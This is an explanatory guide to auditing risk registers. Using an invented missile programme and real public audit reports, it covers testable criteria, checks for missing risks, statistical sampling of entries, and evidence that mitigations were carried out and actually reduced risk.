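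The auditor first checks whether the policy's wording is precise enough to test. If a policy says "Teams should put appropriate mitigations in place for significant risks in a timely manner," two competent auditors could test the same register against it and reach opposite results. Before testing, the auditor asks the organisation to define these terms in writing. "Significant" might mean rated high or moderate, "appropriate" might mean approved by the risk board, and "timely" might mean by the date in the entry. If the organisation won't define them, the auditor reports the sentence as untestable, which is itself a useful finding.

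An organisation that writes its own criterion can change it, even during the audit. The auditor therefore next obtains a dated copy of the version in force when the team made the entry, along with any authorised waivers.

The auditor then looks for what the policy omits, using outside guidance such as ISO 31000 as a benchmark. If the policy doesn't limit who may accept a high risk, the auditor can't count a junior engineer's signature as an exception, but can report the omission separately and recommend a rule. A policy that requires mitigations only for high risks deserves the same attention, since a programme can avoid most mitigations and still comply by rating almost all its risks moderate.

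How an auditor handles an inadequate policy depends on the auditing standard. Under Standard 13.4, internal auditors must use the organisation's criteria if they are adequate, and otherwise identify appropriate ones in discussion with senior management or the board. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can accept the work only if the criteria are suitable, and one who later discovers that they are not must qualify the conclusion or withdraw.

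The auditor's conclusion should cover only compliance with the policy. An auditor can support a claim such as "The company complied with version 3 of its risk policy between January and June." The report should make the policy available to readers so they can judge how much compliance with it matters.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are often in this position. They wrote their own safety frameworks, the policies that set out which safeguards apply as a model becomes more capable. Developers already commission outside tests of particular models and obtain security certifications, but in December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence of outside assurance that developers comply with their frameworks.

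When a policy doesn't specify whether mitigations must work, the auditor may still find a criterion for judging whether they do in the register. Entry 47, for example, requires the prototype computer to run through the full vibration profile without a reset. The programme's own officials set this goal, and it is specific enough to test. The auditor should first check the entry's edit history, because the owner could have made a failed test look like a pass by changing the wording after the two resets of 28 April.

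## Checking that every risk has a recorded mitigation

An auditor can check whether a register records a mitigation for each risk mostly by reading it. However, the register may omit risks that people in the programme know about, and a mitigation field may contain words that nobody could act on. The auditor therefore looks for missing risks first, then decides what an entry must contain before drawing a sample.

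This example uses the missile programme again, with invented figures. On 31 August its register has 240 open risks, 20 high and 220 moderate or low. The criterion is the programme's own approved risk procedure. The auditor announces the audit on 14 September.

### Getting the whole register

The auditor asks for an export from the register's database rather than a printed report, because whoever prepared the report chose which rows and columns to include. The export should cover closed, merged and rejected entries as well as open ones. It should also include the change history, which shows who changed each field, when, and what it contained before.

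The auditor next counts the entries in the export and finds 604, although the missile programme's risk numbers run from 1 to 611. The risk manager explains that five of the seven missing numbers were trial entries and recovers the other two, both closed duplicates, from a backup. The auditor also checks that the number of open risks, 240, matches the total in the August board papers.

An organisation may keep several risk registers in different software. TIGTA, the inspector general for the US tax service, found in *Information Technology Risks Are Identified, Assessed, and Reported* (2019) that four of the service's technology functions tracked risks in one system and two used another, which had no field for mitigation activities or for the reason a risk was closed. When an entry is missing, the auditor should find out whether staff left it blank or the software had no field for it, because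 the remedies differ.

If a risk database keeps no history, auditors can use old copies of the register instead. *The BAS Program Needs to Increase*, the Department of Commerce inspector general's audit of a project to replace the department's financial systems, compared successive versions of the register with the issue log and the executive board's slides. Officials said they reviewed the register weekly and monthly, but 11 of 12 risks that had passed the date on which they could become issues had gone more than three months without a status update.

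### Looking for missing risks

A sample of register entries can't reveal a risk that nobody entered. To find such a risk, the auditor has to start from records outside the register and trace them into it. In their *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), GAO and CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general, expect auditors to document how they checked that a population was complete and valid before sampling it. The manual was written for audits of accounts, but this rule suits a register just as well.

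| Source | What the auditor traces | Missing from the register |
|---|---|---|
| Test-failure reports since January | 25 of 310, at random | 1 |
| Programme's issue log | All 12 issues | 0 |
| Guidance subcontractor's register | Its 15 highest risks | 2 |
| Interviews with eight engineers | The 5 concerns they raise | 0 |

For each item, the auditor searches the closed and rejected entries as well as the open ones. A candidate risk that the board rejected with a reason counts as found. The auditor also accepts a missing entry for a test failure that is too small to need one under the procedure. An issue with no earlier risk entry isn't necessarily an omission, since the Department of Defense accepts that issues can arise from risks nobody recognised. To decide whether it is one, the auditor looks for a memo or test report that described the danger beforehand.

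Interviews work best before the engineers have looked at the register. The auditor asks them, including those who don't own any risks, what is most likely to delay the missile or make it fail. If someone names a problem that is also in the register, the auditor compares the two descriptions, because the register's version may be much milder.

The three missing risks go into the report separately. They aren't among the 240, so no result from the sample will cover them.

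### What an entry must contain

In GAO/CIGIE's template for this kind of test, the auditor writes down what counts as a failure before selecting any items. An auditor who has already seen the entries may be tempted to adjust the definition to fit them. The missile programme's procedure requires six attributes.

| Attribute | The entry passes if | An entry that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment decision | It states mitigate, avoid, transfer or accept | "Ongoing" |
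| Specific action | A reader can tell what someone will do and what result will show it is complete | "Work with supplier" |
| Owner | It names a person who still has the job | "Guidance team" |
| Due date | Each unfinished action has a date | "TBD" |
| Expected residual rating | It gives the likelihood and consequence expected after the action | Blank |
| Recent review | The history shows a review in the past 90 days | Last reviewed in February |

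The auditor counts an entry that fails one or more attributes as a single exception. The Department of Defense also wants a mitigation plan to include the resources it needs and its effect on cost and schedule. The auditor tests for these only if the programme's procedure requires them.

Judging whether an action is specific takes the most care. The plan for one of the tax service's risks read "Coordinate with delivery partners to align on regression testing timeline for FS 19", and TIGTA objected that it gave no further details. The plan would have passed the test above if it had named the partners, the testing dates they had to agree and the signed schedule that would record their agreement.

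If the programme avoids a risk, the entry should point to the changed requirement or design. If it transfers the risk, there should be evidence that the other organisation accepted it, so an entry that reads "Transferred to the range" fails if nobody at the range has agreed. The Department of Defense suggests a written agreement and calls transfer the hardest option to implement, because someone outside the programme has to take on the work.

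### "Monitor" as a mitigation

Registers often list "monitor" as the mitigation. Watching a risk doesn't make it less likely or less harmful, so the word alone fails the test for a specific action. The auditor still reads the rest of the entry, because risk owners use "monitor" to mean different things.

The owner may have decided to accept the risk. Many defence programmes call an accepted risk a "watch item", according to the Department of Defense. The auditor applies the rules for accepted risks to such an entry, and if it has a good reason and the right approval, only the label needs correcting.

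In other entries, monitoring is the first step in a contingency plan. "Check battery deliveries monthly; if they fall below 40, order from the second supplier at the agreed price" passes because it has a trigger and a response that would limit the harm. The Department of Defense lists tracking a key parameter, such as a system's weight, among the ways to control a risk, but pairs it with a control board for that parameter. If the board can refuse a design change that adds weight, the tracking can help control the risk. A monthly weight chart that nobody has to act on would fail.

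The auditor can settle most cases by asking the owner what would happen if the figures got worse, and at what figure it would happen. If the owner has a sensible answer that isn't written down, the entry still fails, because the check covers only what is recorded. The auditor notes the answer because the owner can fix the entry by adding it.

### One mitigation for several risks

One action can mitigate several risks. For example, a second vibration table could shorten the wait to test the guidance computer, the seeker and the fin motors, and so reduce the risk of delay to each. The auditor accepts a shared action if each entry explains how it reduces that particular risk and gives the risk's expected residual rating. An entry that cited the table as a mitigation for late software would fail, because the table would not reduce that risk.

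The auditor can sort all 240 entries by the text of their actions in a few minutes to see which phrases the owners have copied. If owners have pasted "Weekly engineering review" into dozens of entries, most of those entries will usually fail the check. The auditor reports any failures found this way but leaves them out of the sampled failure rate, because including the results of a search for bad entries would inflate the rate.

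The report also needs to mention shared actions when they pass. If the second table arrives late, all three risks stay high at once, which the board can't see from three separate rows.

### Accepted risks

An accepted risk needs no mitigating action, so the auditor marks the action, its due date and the expected residual rating as not applicable. In their place the entry needs:

- a reason that applies to this risk, such as a comparison of the cost of mitigation with the likely loss;
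- a dated approval from someone with authority to accept a risk at its current rating;
- a date or event that will make the approver look at the decision again.

The current rating matters because risks change. If a subsystem lead accepted a risk when it was moderate and it has since become high, the old signature doesn't cover it. "Low priority" is not a sufficient reason, because it repeats the rating without explaining why the programme should accept the risk.

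TIGTA's audit shows why approval alone isn't enough. The auditors picked five of the technology organisation's formal risk acceptances. All five had proper approvals, but none had had the quarterly reviews that the organisation's rules also called for. When the auditors checked all 20 acceptances, they found that 19 had missed their quarterly reviews. For 16, the reassessment came, or was due, a year or more after management accepted the risk. The office responsible for the reviews had let staff in the functions and programmes set the dates. TIGTA recommended reassessing accepted risks quarterly, or at another reasonable interval, set by the risk owner, within the year.

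Auditors also need to check the change history in two other cases. The first is a blank treatment field, which doesn't mean that the programme has accepted the risk, even if the owner says everyone understood it that way, because a particular person has to decide to accept it. The second is an entry that the owner changed from "mitigate" to "accept" after the mitigation failed. The change may be right, but the approval should show that the approver knew about the failure.

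### Entries filled in just before the audit

Staff tend to fill in missing details in a register once they hear of an audit. Between 15 and 18 September, one user account adds due dates to 31 of the missile programme's entries. The auditor tests every entry as it stood on 31 August, before the audit was announced, so a date added in September doesn't turn a failure into a pass. To be fair to the programme and keep the board informed, the report can state that the missing dates have since been added.

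A late entry may still be accurate. If the owner set a deadline in June but did not record it until September, an email or board minute from June will show this. The auditor then classes the exception as late recording, which is less serious than having no deadline. However, a burst of reviews in the week before the fieldwork can't show that anyone reviewed the risks every 90 days through the spring.

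False dates are much more serious. If the history shows that someone entered a review in September and dated it July, the auditor has reason to doubt that person's other entries. GAO and CIGIE advise auditors to discuss suspected non-compliance with managers above the level of those involved, where possible.

### Choosing 79 of the 240 risks

If checking each entry, including its history and approvals, takes 45 minutes, checking all 240 would take 180 hours. The auditor instead tests all 20 high risks and a random 59 of the other 220, a total of 79 entries, which takes about 59 hours. Dividing a population into groups with similar characteristics is called stratification, a term that AUASB, the Australian auditing standards board, defines in its sampling standard. The auditor tests every high risk because even one failure there could matter a great deal. Testing them all also leaves no sampling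 error for that group.

For the other 220, the auditor numbers the entries, uses software to pick 59 at random, and records the seed so that someone else can repeat the draw. TIGTA's auditors instead used judgement to select three risks from each function or programme, favouring the more significant ones, and stated that the results couldn't be projected to the rest. This kind of selection can expose bad entries quickly, but it can't be used to estimate how many others there are.

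The number 59 comes from the failure rate the auditor is prepared to tolerate. GAO auditors generally use 5 per cent when they test transactions for compliance, and here that would be 11 of the 220 risks. Suppose exactly 5 per cent of the entries fail. Each random draw then has a 0.95 chance of picking a good one, and the chance that all 59 are good is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

If 5 per cent or more of the entries failed, the auditor would see a clean sample of 59 less than 5 per cent of the time. A sample of 59 with no failures therefore supports the conclusion, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 5 per cent fail. GAO/CIGIE give a minimum of 58 for the same settings, but 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051, so 59 is the smallest sample that gets below 0.05. GAO/CIGIE allow 80 per cent confidence and a sample of 32 where the auditor has found that an organisation's compliance controls are effective.

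This arithmetic treats the population as very large, and GAO/CIGIE's minimums are for populations of more than 5,000. With only 220 risks, each good entry the auditor draws makes the next more likely to be bad. If 11 of the 220 were bad, a sample of 59 would have about a 2.9 per cent chance of missing them all, and 52 entries would be enough for 95 per cent confidence. The auditor keeps the sample at 59 because it gives a small margin and readers can check the calculation.

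The result depends on some assumptions:

- Each of the 220 entries had the same chance of selection, and nobody exchanged an awkward one for an easier one.
- The conclusion covers only those 220 entries, as they stood on 31 August.
- The auditor applied one definition of an exception, fixed in advance, to every entry.
- The auditor judged each entry correctly.

The last assumption is easy to forget. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for audits of US listed companies, notes that evaluating a sample addresses only whether the sample contains a proportionate share of the failures. The confidence level therefore offers no protection if the auditor wrongly accepts "monitor" as a mitigation 59 times.

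Some sampled entries can't be tested as planned. One is a duplicate that the risk manager forgot to close. The test doesn't apply to it, so the auditor replaces it with the next entry in the random order. Another refers to a plan in the subcontractor's restricted database, so the auditor travels to the subcontractor's office to read it. If the subcontractor had refused access and no other evidence existed, the entry would have counted as an exception. Both GAO/CIGIE and AUASB have this rule, so there is no advantage in withholding a file.

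### Six exceptions

The auditor tests the whole sample even after the first failures appear, as GAO and CIGIE require for compliance tests. Two high risks and four of the 59 others fail.

| Risk | Group | Entry on 31 August | Class of exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | High | "Monitor battery supplier"; no trigger or response | No mitigation |
| 463 | High | Accepted with a reason; signed by a subsystem lead | Approver lacked authority |
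| 131 | Sampled | "Monitor" | No mitigation |
| 288 | Sampled | "Continue coordination with range" | Action not specific |
| 340 | Sampled | Clear action and owner; no due date | Incomplete |
| 505 | Sampled | Accepted; no reason or approval | Unsupported acceptance |

These classes separate problems that need different remedies. Someone has to decide what to do about risk 212, whereas the owner of risk 340 may only need to enter a date. TIGTA used a simpler scheme of "not detailed", "not available" and "not applicable", which still distinguishes a vague plan from an absent one.

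In the random sample, four failures in 59 is a rate of 6.8 per cent. The rate among all 220 could be higher, because the sample may by luck have included fewer bad entries than its share. To find the upper limit, the auditor looks for the failure rate *p* at which a sample of 59 would contain four or fewer exceptions only 5 per cent of the time:

Σ C(59, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)⁵⁹⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed from *k* = 0 to 4.

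The upper limit is about 15 per cent, or 33 of the 220 risks. Auditors usually take this figure from software or a published table. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which comes from the US accountants' institute, gives 14.7 per cent for four exceptions in 60 items and 15.9 per cent for four in 55. A calculation for a population of exactly 220 lowers the limit to 30 risks, or 13.6 per cent.

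The lower limit, by the same method, is a little over 2 per cent, so the auditor hasn't shown that more than 5 per cent of the entries fail. The sample was meant to show that fewer than 5 per cent fail, and it doesn't show that either. Even one exception would have left that claim unsupported, because the table's upper limit for one exception in 60 items is 7.7 per cent.

Pooling the groups and reporting six failures in 79 would also be wrong. The auditor tested every high risk but only about a quarter of the rest, so pooling gives the high risks too much weight. A better estimate for the whole register adds the two failures found among the high risks to 6.8 per cent of the other 220 risks, which gives about 17 of 240, or 7 per cent.

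A programme manager who sees a disappointing result may ask the auditor to test more entries. GAO/CIGIE advise consulting a sampling specialist first, and tell auditors not to evaluate the enlarged sample with the original tables, because a second chance makes it easier for a bad register to pass. Suppose an auditor finds one exception in 59 entries, tests another 34 and passes the register if those are clean. One exception in 93 would satisfy the 5 per cent limit if the auditor had planned to test 93 from the start. But under this two-stage test, a register with a 5 per cent failure rate has a 4.8 per cent chance of passing with a clean first sample, and a further 2.6 per cent chance of passing with one exception followed by 34 clean entries. The risk of wrongly passing it rises to about 7.5 per cent.

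The search for missing risks has sampling error too. One of the 25 test-failure reports should have led to a register entry and didn't. In McGraw Hill's table, one exception in a sample of 25 gives an upper limit of 17.7 per cent for the exception rate. The auditor can say that the register has gaps, but would need to trace many more reports to say that they are few.

### The finding

The finding combines the criterion, condition, cause and effect with a recommendation. The auditor writes:

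> **Some open risks have no adequate recorded treatment, including two of the 20 rated high.** Version 4 of the programme's risk procedure requires every open risk to have a treatment decision, a specific action, a named owner, a due date, an expected residual rating and a review within the past 90 days. An accepted risk needs a reason and an approval instead of an action. The programme manager must approve the acceptance of a high risk, and the risk board must approve any other. On 31 August, the register contained 240 open risks. We tested all 20 high risks, and two failed. Risk 212, the possible loss of the only battery supplier, had no mitigation beyond "monitor", yet the August chart for senior leaders showed it as under mitigation. A subsystem lead had accepted risk 463, which could cost $6 million, without the necessary authority or the programme manager's knowledge. We also tested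 a random sample of 59 of the 220 moderate and low risks, and four failed (6.8 per cent). We are 95 per cent confident that the failure rate among the 220 is no higher than about 15 per cent, or 33 risks, but we cannot conclude that it is below the 5 per cent limit we agreed with the risk board before testing. We then traced 57 test failures, issues, subcontractor risks and staff concerns to the register. Three should have had an entry and did not, so the programme has more than 240 open risks. These failures occurred because the register software accepts any text as a mitigation, lets owners leave the due date blank and allows any user to mark a risk as accepted, and because nobody checks the subcontractor's register against the programme's. The programme manager should decide on a treatment for risks 212 and 463 within two weeks. The risk manager should correct the other four entries, add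 the three missing risks, review the 161 moderate and low risks we did not test, and compare the two registers every month. The risk manager should also change the software so that owners cannot save an entry without a due date or, for an accepted risk, an authorised approval. We did not test whether owners carried out the recorded mitigations or whether those mitigations reduced the risks.

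## Checking that mitigations were carried out and reduced the risk

The best evidence that a team carried out a mitigation is usually in records that other people keep for other purposes, such as accounts, contracts, schedules and laboratory logs. Checking whether the mitigation reduced the risk requires further tests, and sometimes nobody can measure the effect.

### Tracing an entry to evidence outside the register

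After the prototype guidance computer reset twice in April, the risk board added a new power connector to the burn-down plan for entry 47. Several records could provide evidence that the team fitted it, but none would be conclusive.

| Record | What it can establish | What the auditor still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Budget line and ledger | Someone set money aside and spent it | What the money bought |
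| Contract change | The supplier must do the extra work | Whether the supplier did it |
| Task in the master schedule | The work has dates and a person responsible | Whether "100% complete" reflects a result |
| Test log | The result, compared with the threshold | Which version of the hardware was on the table |
| Configuration record | Which parts and drawings make up each unit | Whether the tested version is the one going into production |

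The auditor finds the engineering change that introduced the connector, then the invoice for the part, then the log of the successful repeat test on 27 May. The log gives the computer's serial number, and the configuration record shows which connector that computer had. If a technician fitted that connector by hand and the production drawing specifies a different part, the test result is weak evidence about the computers the programme will buy.

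Missing funding is often the first sign that a mitigation is in trouble. The Department of Defense wants mitigations in the budget and the master schedule, and AcqNotes' *Risk Mitigation Plan* also suggests checking that the programme's forecast of its final cost includes them. If a $2 million mitigation appears in neither the budget nor the forecast, the auditor should ask who is paying for it. It may be unfunded, or the work may already have been in the contract.

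The auditor can also trace from the master schedule back to the register, listing the mitigation tasks that have slipped and checking whether the register still shows them as on time.

GAO considers original documents generally more reliable than copies, and evidence the auditor obtains directly more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else. A log the auditor downloads from the laboratory's system is therefore better evidence than a PDF from the risk owner. GAO also gives more weight to testimony from people who can speak freely, so the auditor should interview the test technician without the guidance lead in the room.

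### Testing the design and operation of a control

Some mitigations are controls that people apply repeatedly. Suppose the subcontractor inspects every circuit board under a microscope to keep cracked ones out of the guidance computer. The auditor tests separately whether the inspection could catch the cracks (its design) and whether the inspector carried it out properly from January to June (its operating effectiveness).

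The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, describes how to test both. To test the design, the auditor questions staff, observes the work and inspects documents. A walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one item through the whole process, is usually enough. Following one board across the workshop might reveal a design flaw, such as the inspector examining the board before a technician presses the connector into place, which is the step that causes the cracks.

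For operating effectiveness, PCAOB ranks the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest:

- asking the inspector what she does, which is never sufficient alone;
- watching her work, although she may take more care while someone is watching;
- reading the inspection records for 25 boards from different weeks;
- repeating the inspection on those 25 boards.

The PCAOB expects more evidence where a control carries more risk, and it treats tests covering a longer period as stronger evidence. A control can lapse occasionally and still be effective. Missing one inspection in 25 may matter little if a later test would find the crack, but it may matter a great deal if the part is next tested in flight.

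These rules come from accounting, where repeating a calculation usually shows whether the first answer was right. With hardware, an auditor who repeats an inspection using the same microscope could miss the same hairline crack the inspector missed. An independent test by another method, such as an X-ray at a separate laboratory, could find it. Such tests cost more, so it makes sense to reserve them for controls whose failure would do serious harm.

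A one-off mitigation, such as the redesigned board mount in entry 47, has no period of operation to sample, so the auditor checks the test that justified it. The auditor then confirms that the change is still in the current drawings, because a later redesign could have removed it.

### Grading the work separately from its effect

TIGTA's *Some Corrective Actions to Address Reported Information Technology Weaknesses* (2024) reports separately whether actions were carried out and whether they worked. The auditors chose 20 higher-risk actions from 270 that the US tax service's technology organisation had closed. The actions came from earlier audits rather than a risk register, but auditors can use the same method to check recorded mitigations. The service had fully implemented 19 of the 20. Of those 19, 16 were effective, one was not, and the auditors couldn't test the other two because the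 systems were changing. The auditors picked the 20 by judgement, so the results don't give a success rate for the 270.

The ineffective action concerned old software. The service had promised a process for documenting the risk of continuing to use such software, and it built one. But in March 2024 the auditors found 939 old software items running on the network, and the service could produce a risk decision for only three of them.

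The one action that was not fully implemented was the service's commitment to fix security weaknesses on time. To close it, staff supplied an updated procedure and a desk guide. The office that approved the closure said its reviews focused on policies and procedures. When TIGTA examined scans from 2023, 14 of 23 items had exceeded the 60-day limit. Neither those scans nor the desk guide can establish how quickly the service was fixing weaknesses when it closed the action in 2020.

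Some of TIGTA's "effective" grades also rest on stronger evidence than others. The auditors tested an action on approving purchases by reading ten acquisition plans, and found the right signature on each. Another action concerned fixing weaknesses in a system for employees' own devices. For this one, the auditors confirmed that staff were carrying out security reviews and reporting the results. That shows staff were looking for weaknesses, but not how quickly anyone fixed them. An audit report should therefore give the evidence beside each grade.

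### Lowered ratings

To test a lowered rating, the auditor first finds the result that justified it. The result should predate the change and meet a threshold the programme set beforehand. The auditor then considers whether the result explains the size of the fall and whether something else, such as a postponed flight, could have caused the fall.

A risk board's approval doesn't show that a mitigation was carried out or that it reduced the risk. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body for the auditing profession, warns that checking that someone signed off on a review gives little or no evidence by itself that the review was effective. The auditor needs to know what the board read, what it asked and what it did when an answer was unsatisfactory. If the board's papers contained only the old and new ratings, it had no means of spotting a false rating.

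Most mitigations reduce the likelihood of an event. If the owner has lowered the consequence rating instead, the auditor looks for something that would limit the damage, such as a second supplier already under contract. The auditor also looks for failed tests that didn't lead to a higher rating, because reviewing only lowered ratings would miss them.

### Closed risks and deferred steps

A programme can close a risk because the event can no longer happen, because the remaining risk is small enough under its procedure, or because the risk has become an issue. Each reason needs its own evidence. If the risk has become an issue, the auditor checks that an entry in the issue log replaced the risk entry on the day it closed. For the other two reasons, the auditor reads the closing evidence and then searches later failure reports for the same fault. Closure files often contain little evidence,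 as TIGTA found in its 2019 audit of risk records.

The tax service closed another action in TIGTA's 2024 sample too early. It had promised to study ways of encrypting data that it shared with private debt collectors, and then to choose and approve a solution. It closed the action in July 2019 based on the study, but didn't choose a solution until February 2023. The closing document was genuine, but it covered only the study. The auditor should therefore compare the evidence with every verb in the recorded action.

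When a programme has closed an action too early, TIGTA has recommended reopening it and monitoring it until the work is complete. In another case, TIGTA asked the service to confirm by testing that it could restore essential functions within the permitted time.

Moving a step to a later date isn't necessarily a failure. The auditor looks in the change history for the original date, the number of times it has moved, and the reason and approval for each move. The planned fall in the risk rating should move to the new date too. The new date must also leave time to act on a bad result. If the qualification test of the guidance computer moved from June to late September, the programme could still hold it before the October flight, but it would be too late to order an older computer if the new one failed. Deferring the test would therefore remove the contingency plan, and the entry should record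 this.

### A rating that fell before the test

The invented missile programme's register also includes risk 318, which is that the lining of the rocket motor may separate from the propellant in the cold. If it does, the programme will have to scrap its first production batch, at a cost of $50 million. The risk's owner puts the probability at 40 per cent. The plan is to spend $3 million on a new adhesive and prove that it holds.

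| Step, with its test of completion | Due | Cost | Probability afterwards | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench samples hold at −40°C | 31 March | $0.6 million | 40% | $20 million |
| Subcontractor casts two full-size motors with the new adhesive | 31 May | $1.4 million | 40% | $20 million |
| Both motors go through ten cycles of cold and heat, and X-rays show no separation | 31 July | $1.0 million | 10% | $5 million |

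The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the $50 million. If the plan works, the expected loss would fall by $15 million at a cost of $3 million, a net gain of $12 million. On the Defense Department's grid, the rating would fall from 2, 4 (moderate) to 1, 4 (low). The first two steps bring no reduction, because the programme decided in advance that only the full-size test would show whether the adhesive works.

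On 31 August the register lists risk 318 as low, with an expected loss of $5 million. To test the ratings, the auditor extracts all 34 reductions made since January from the change history. For each one, the auditor compares the planned date of the reduction, the date the owner made it, and the date of the result that supports it. Nine owners lowered a rating on exactly the planned day. Test programmes seldom run exactly to schedule, so the auditor starts with those nine.

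Eight of them have a satisfactory result dated on or before the change. For risk 318 the third date is blank. The owner lowered the rating on 31 July with the comment "per plan", and the risk board approved it on 6 August in a batch with other changes. The auditor then goes to the outside records:

- The master schedule shows the test as 60 per cent complete, with a new finish date of 20 October.
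- The ledger shows that the programme has spent $2.4 million of the $3 million.
- The laboratory's log shows that the temperature chamber broke down on 24 July, after six of the ten cycles. Nobody has X-rayed the motors.
- The production drawing still specifies the old adhesive, because engineers are waiting for the result before they change it.

On the programme's own figures, the expected loss is still $20 million, which is $15 million more than the register shows. AcqNotes calls the planned rating for each step the "risk level if successful", and this step hasn't yet succeeded. The $20 million is an average, since the programme will lose either $50 million or nothing from this event.

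The plan gives no credit for a partial test because damage from repeated heating and cooling builds up, and the lining may separate only in the last four cycles. The owner may argue that six cycles out of ten deserve six tenths of the credit, but that would put the probability at 22 per cent, so the likelihood score would be 2 and the risk would still be moderate.

The error has already affected a decision. The programme keeps a reserve equal to the total expected loss from its open risks, and on 10 August it released $15 million of that reserve to pay for other work. The auditor traces the remaining 25 reductions, finds support for them all, and writes:

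> **The register shows risk 318 as low, although the motors have not passed the test that would justify this rating.** Version 4 of the programme's risk procedure allows an owner to lower a rating only after the relevant step has met its test of completion. For risk 318, two motors must complete ten temperature cycles without separation of the lining. The laboratory stopped the test after six cycles on 24 July because its chamber broke down, and plans to finish it by 20 October. The owner still lowered the rating on 31 July, and the risk board approved the change on 6 August. On the programme's estimates, the expected loss on 31 August was $20 million, not the $5 million in the register, so the programme released $15 million of reserve too early. The board did not notice the error because its papers list planned and new ratings without the test results. The owner should restore the previous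 rating now. The programme manager should decide how to cover the $15 million before production of the motors begins in December, and the board should require the test result before it approves any reduction. We traced all 34 reductions made between 1 January and 31 August, and this was the only one without support. We have no evidence that the new adhesive is defective, and we did not estimate the probability of separation ourselves.

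The last sentence matters because readers could easily take "has not passed" to mean "has failed". If the lining had separated in the test, the finding would have been more serious, and the owner would have had to consider a probability above 40 per cent. The auditor also does not accuse the owner of dishonesty, because the comment "per plan" suggests that the owner updated the register from the calendar, and the auditor has found nothing worse.

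### When the auditor needs a specialist

An auditor without an engineering degree can establish everything in the finding on risk 318, because it depends on dates, documents and a written threshold. But judging whether the test is good enough to support a probability of 10 per cent requires someone who understands rocket motors.

A short calculation gives the specialist a precise question. Assume that before the test there is a 40 per cent chance that the new adhesive is unsound, that an unsound adhesive would ruin the batch, and that a sound one always passes. Let *d* be the chance that the test exposes an unsound adhesive. After a pass, the probability that the adhesive is unsound is

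0.4(1 − *d*) / [0.4(1 − *d*) + 0.6].

For this to equal 10 per cent, *d* must be five sixths, or about 83 per cent. The auditor can therefore ask whether two motors and ten cycles would expose a bad adhesive at least five times in six. If the specialist thinks three times in four is more realistic, a pass leaves a probability of about 14 per cent and an expected loss of about $7 million. The rating would still be low, but the reserve would be about $2 million short.

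GAO's *Competence*, a chapter of the Yellow Book, requires the audit team to determine that any specialist it uses is qualified and competent in the field. Relevant factors include professional certification, reputation, previous work and anything that might bias the specialist's judgement. In a narrow field such as rocket propulsion, many of the best-qualified people will have worked for the subcontractor or one of its rivals, so the auditor should ask about such ties before sharing any documents. GAO counts people with information technology skills as auditors rather than outside specialists.

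### When nobody can measure the effect

Suppose a programme thinks there is a 10 per cent chance each year that an intruder will steal its design files. It installs a new login system, and a year passes without a theft. Even if the new system were useless, there would have been a 90 per cent chance of that result. It would take 29 years in a row without a theft to reject an unchanged 10 per cent risk with 95 per cent confidence (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), and by then the system and the intruders would have changed. It is similarly difficult to tell whether safeguards against rare misuse of an AI model work.

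The auditor can still gather indirect evidence. Hired testers can try to break in, and the auditor can check login records for signs that staff have found ways around the system. If the testers fail, the system withstood the methods they tried, which supports a lower rating but doesn't establish that the yearly probability is now, say, 3 per cent.

When evidence is limited in this way, GAO suggests looking for independent corroboration, narrowing the audit's objective, or limiting the conclusion to what the evidence supports and describing the evidence's limits. The auditor of the login system could write: "The programme installed the system and staff used it throughout the year. Its design addresses the two most likely routes of attack. We could not determine how much it reduced the probability of theft."

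The auditor then checks whether the lower rating is justified. If the programme's procedure allows a rating to be lowered on expert judgement, the auditor checks who made the judgement and whether the reasons are on file, and reports the new rating as an estimate. If the procedure requires a measured result, the lower rating is an exception even though the team did all the work. The auditor should also find out why there is no measurement. If a test was available and nobody ran it, the auditor records a finding against the programme. If a test will become possible later, the report should give the date and recommend keeping the old rating until then.

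One of the two actions TIGTA couldn't test shows why a risk's rating shouldn't drop automatically when the work is completed. The tax service had agreed to run a tool to find personal data on its internal websites. It closed the action in October 2016, but reopened it after the tool proved ineffective. It closed the action again in October 2019 with a new tool. When TIGTA did its audit in 2023 and 2024, the service was still testing whether the new tool worked.

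## What public audits have found in risk registers

Public audits don't give a general rate at which register entries turn out to have no mitigation, which would help an auditor plan a sample. They do show what goes wrong in the registers that were audited. In the cases below, auditors describe outdated entries, missed reviews and planned work that came too late more often than blank mitigation fields, which are rarely the main complaint.

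### Australia's reviews of major defence projects

The Australian National Audit Office's *2024–25 Major Projects Report* is the eighteenth edition of a yearly review, one of the longest public series of its kind. It covers 21 defence acquisitions, including frigates, fighter aircraft and an air traffic control system, with approved budgets totalling A$81.5 billion. The review grew out of a Senate committee's complaint in 2003 that it could not see clearly how major projects were progressing.

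The Department of Defence writes a summary sheet for each project, following guidelines that a parliamentary committee endorses, and the auditors then review the sheets. For 2024–25 they saw two drafts and a final version between May and October 2025, read project documents, spoke to Defence staff and considered comments from contractors. This was a limited assurance review, and the auditors relied mainly on officials' statements and documents. The review cost about A$1.6 million, or roughly A$76,000 a project.

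The drafts were better than in earlier years. In the first round, the auditors raised 461 points for Defence to act on, down from 1,038 the year before. They call this a 44 per cent reduction, but it is a 56 per cent reduction, since 461 is 44 per cent of 1,038.

The sheets list only the risks and issues that Defence rates high or very high. In earlier editions, the Auditor-General's conclusion did not cover these lists, so Defence's account of its risks appeared in an audit report without the auditor's assurance. The 2024–25 conclusion was the first to cover every part of the sheets, including risks, issues and forecast dates.

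| | Reported in 2024–25 | Downgraded or retired | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major risks | 74 | 27 | 47 |
| Major issues | 34 | 23 | 11 |
| Total | 108 | 50 | 58 |

The total was about 50 per cent higher than the previous year's 71, but this may not mean that Australian projects had become riskier. The Australian National Audit Office warns against comparing its summary figures with earlier years, because the selection of projects has changed and Defence has withheld some data. The count also depends on how far along each project is. The air traffic control system, CMATS, had 12 major risks and four major issues, while a nearly finished project to buy tanks and other armoured vehicles had none.

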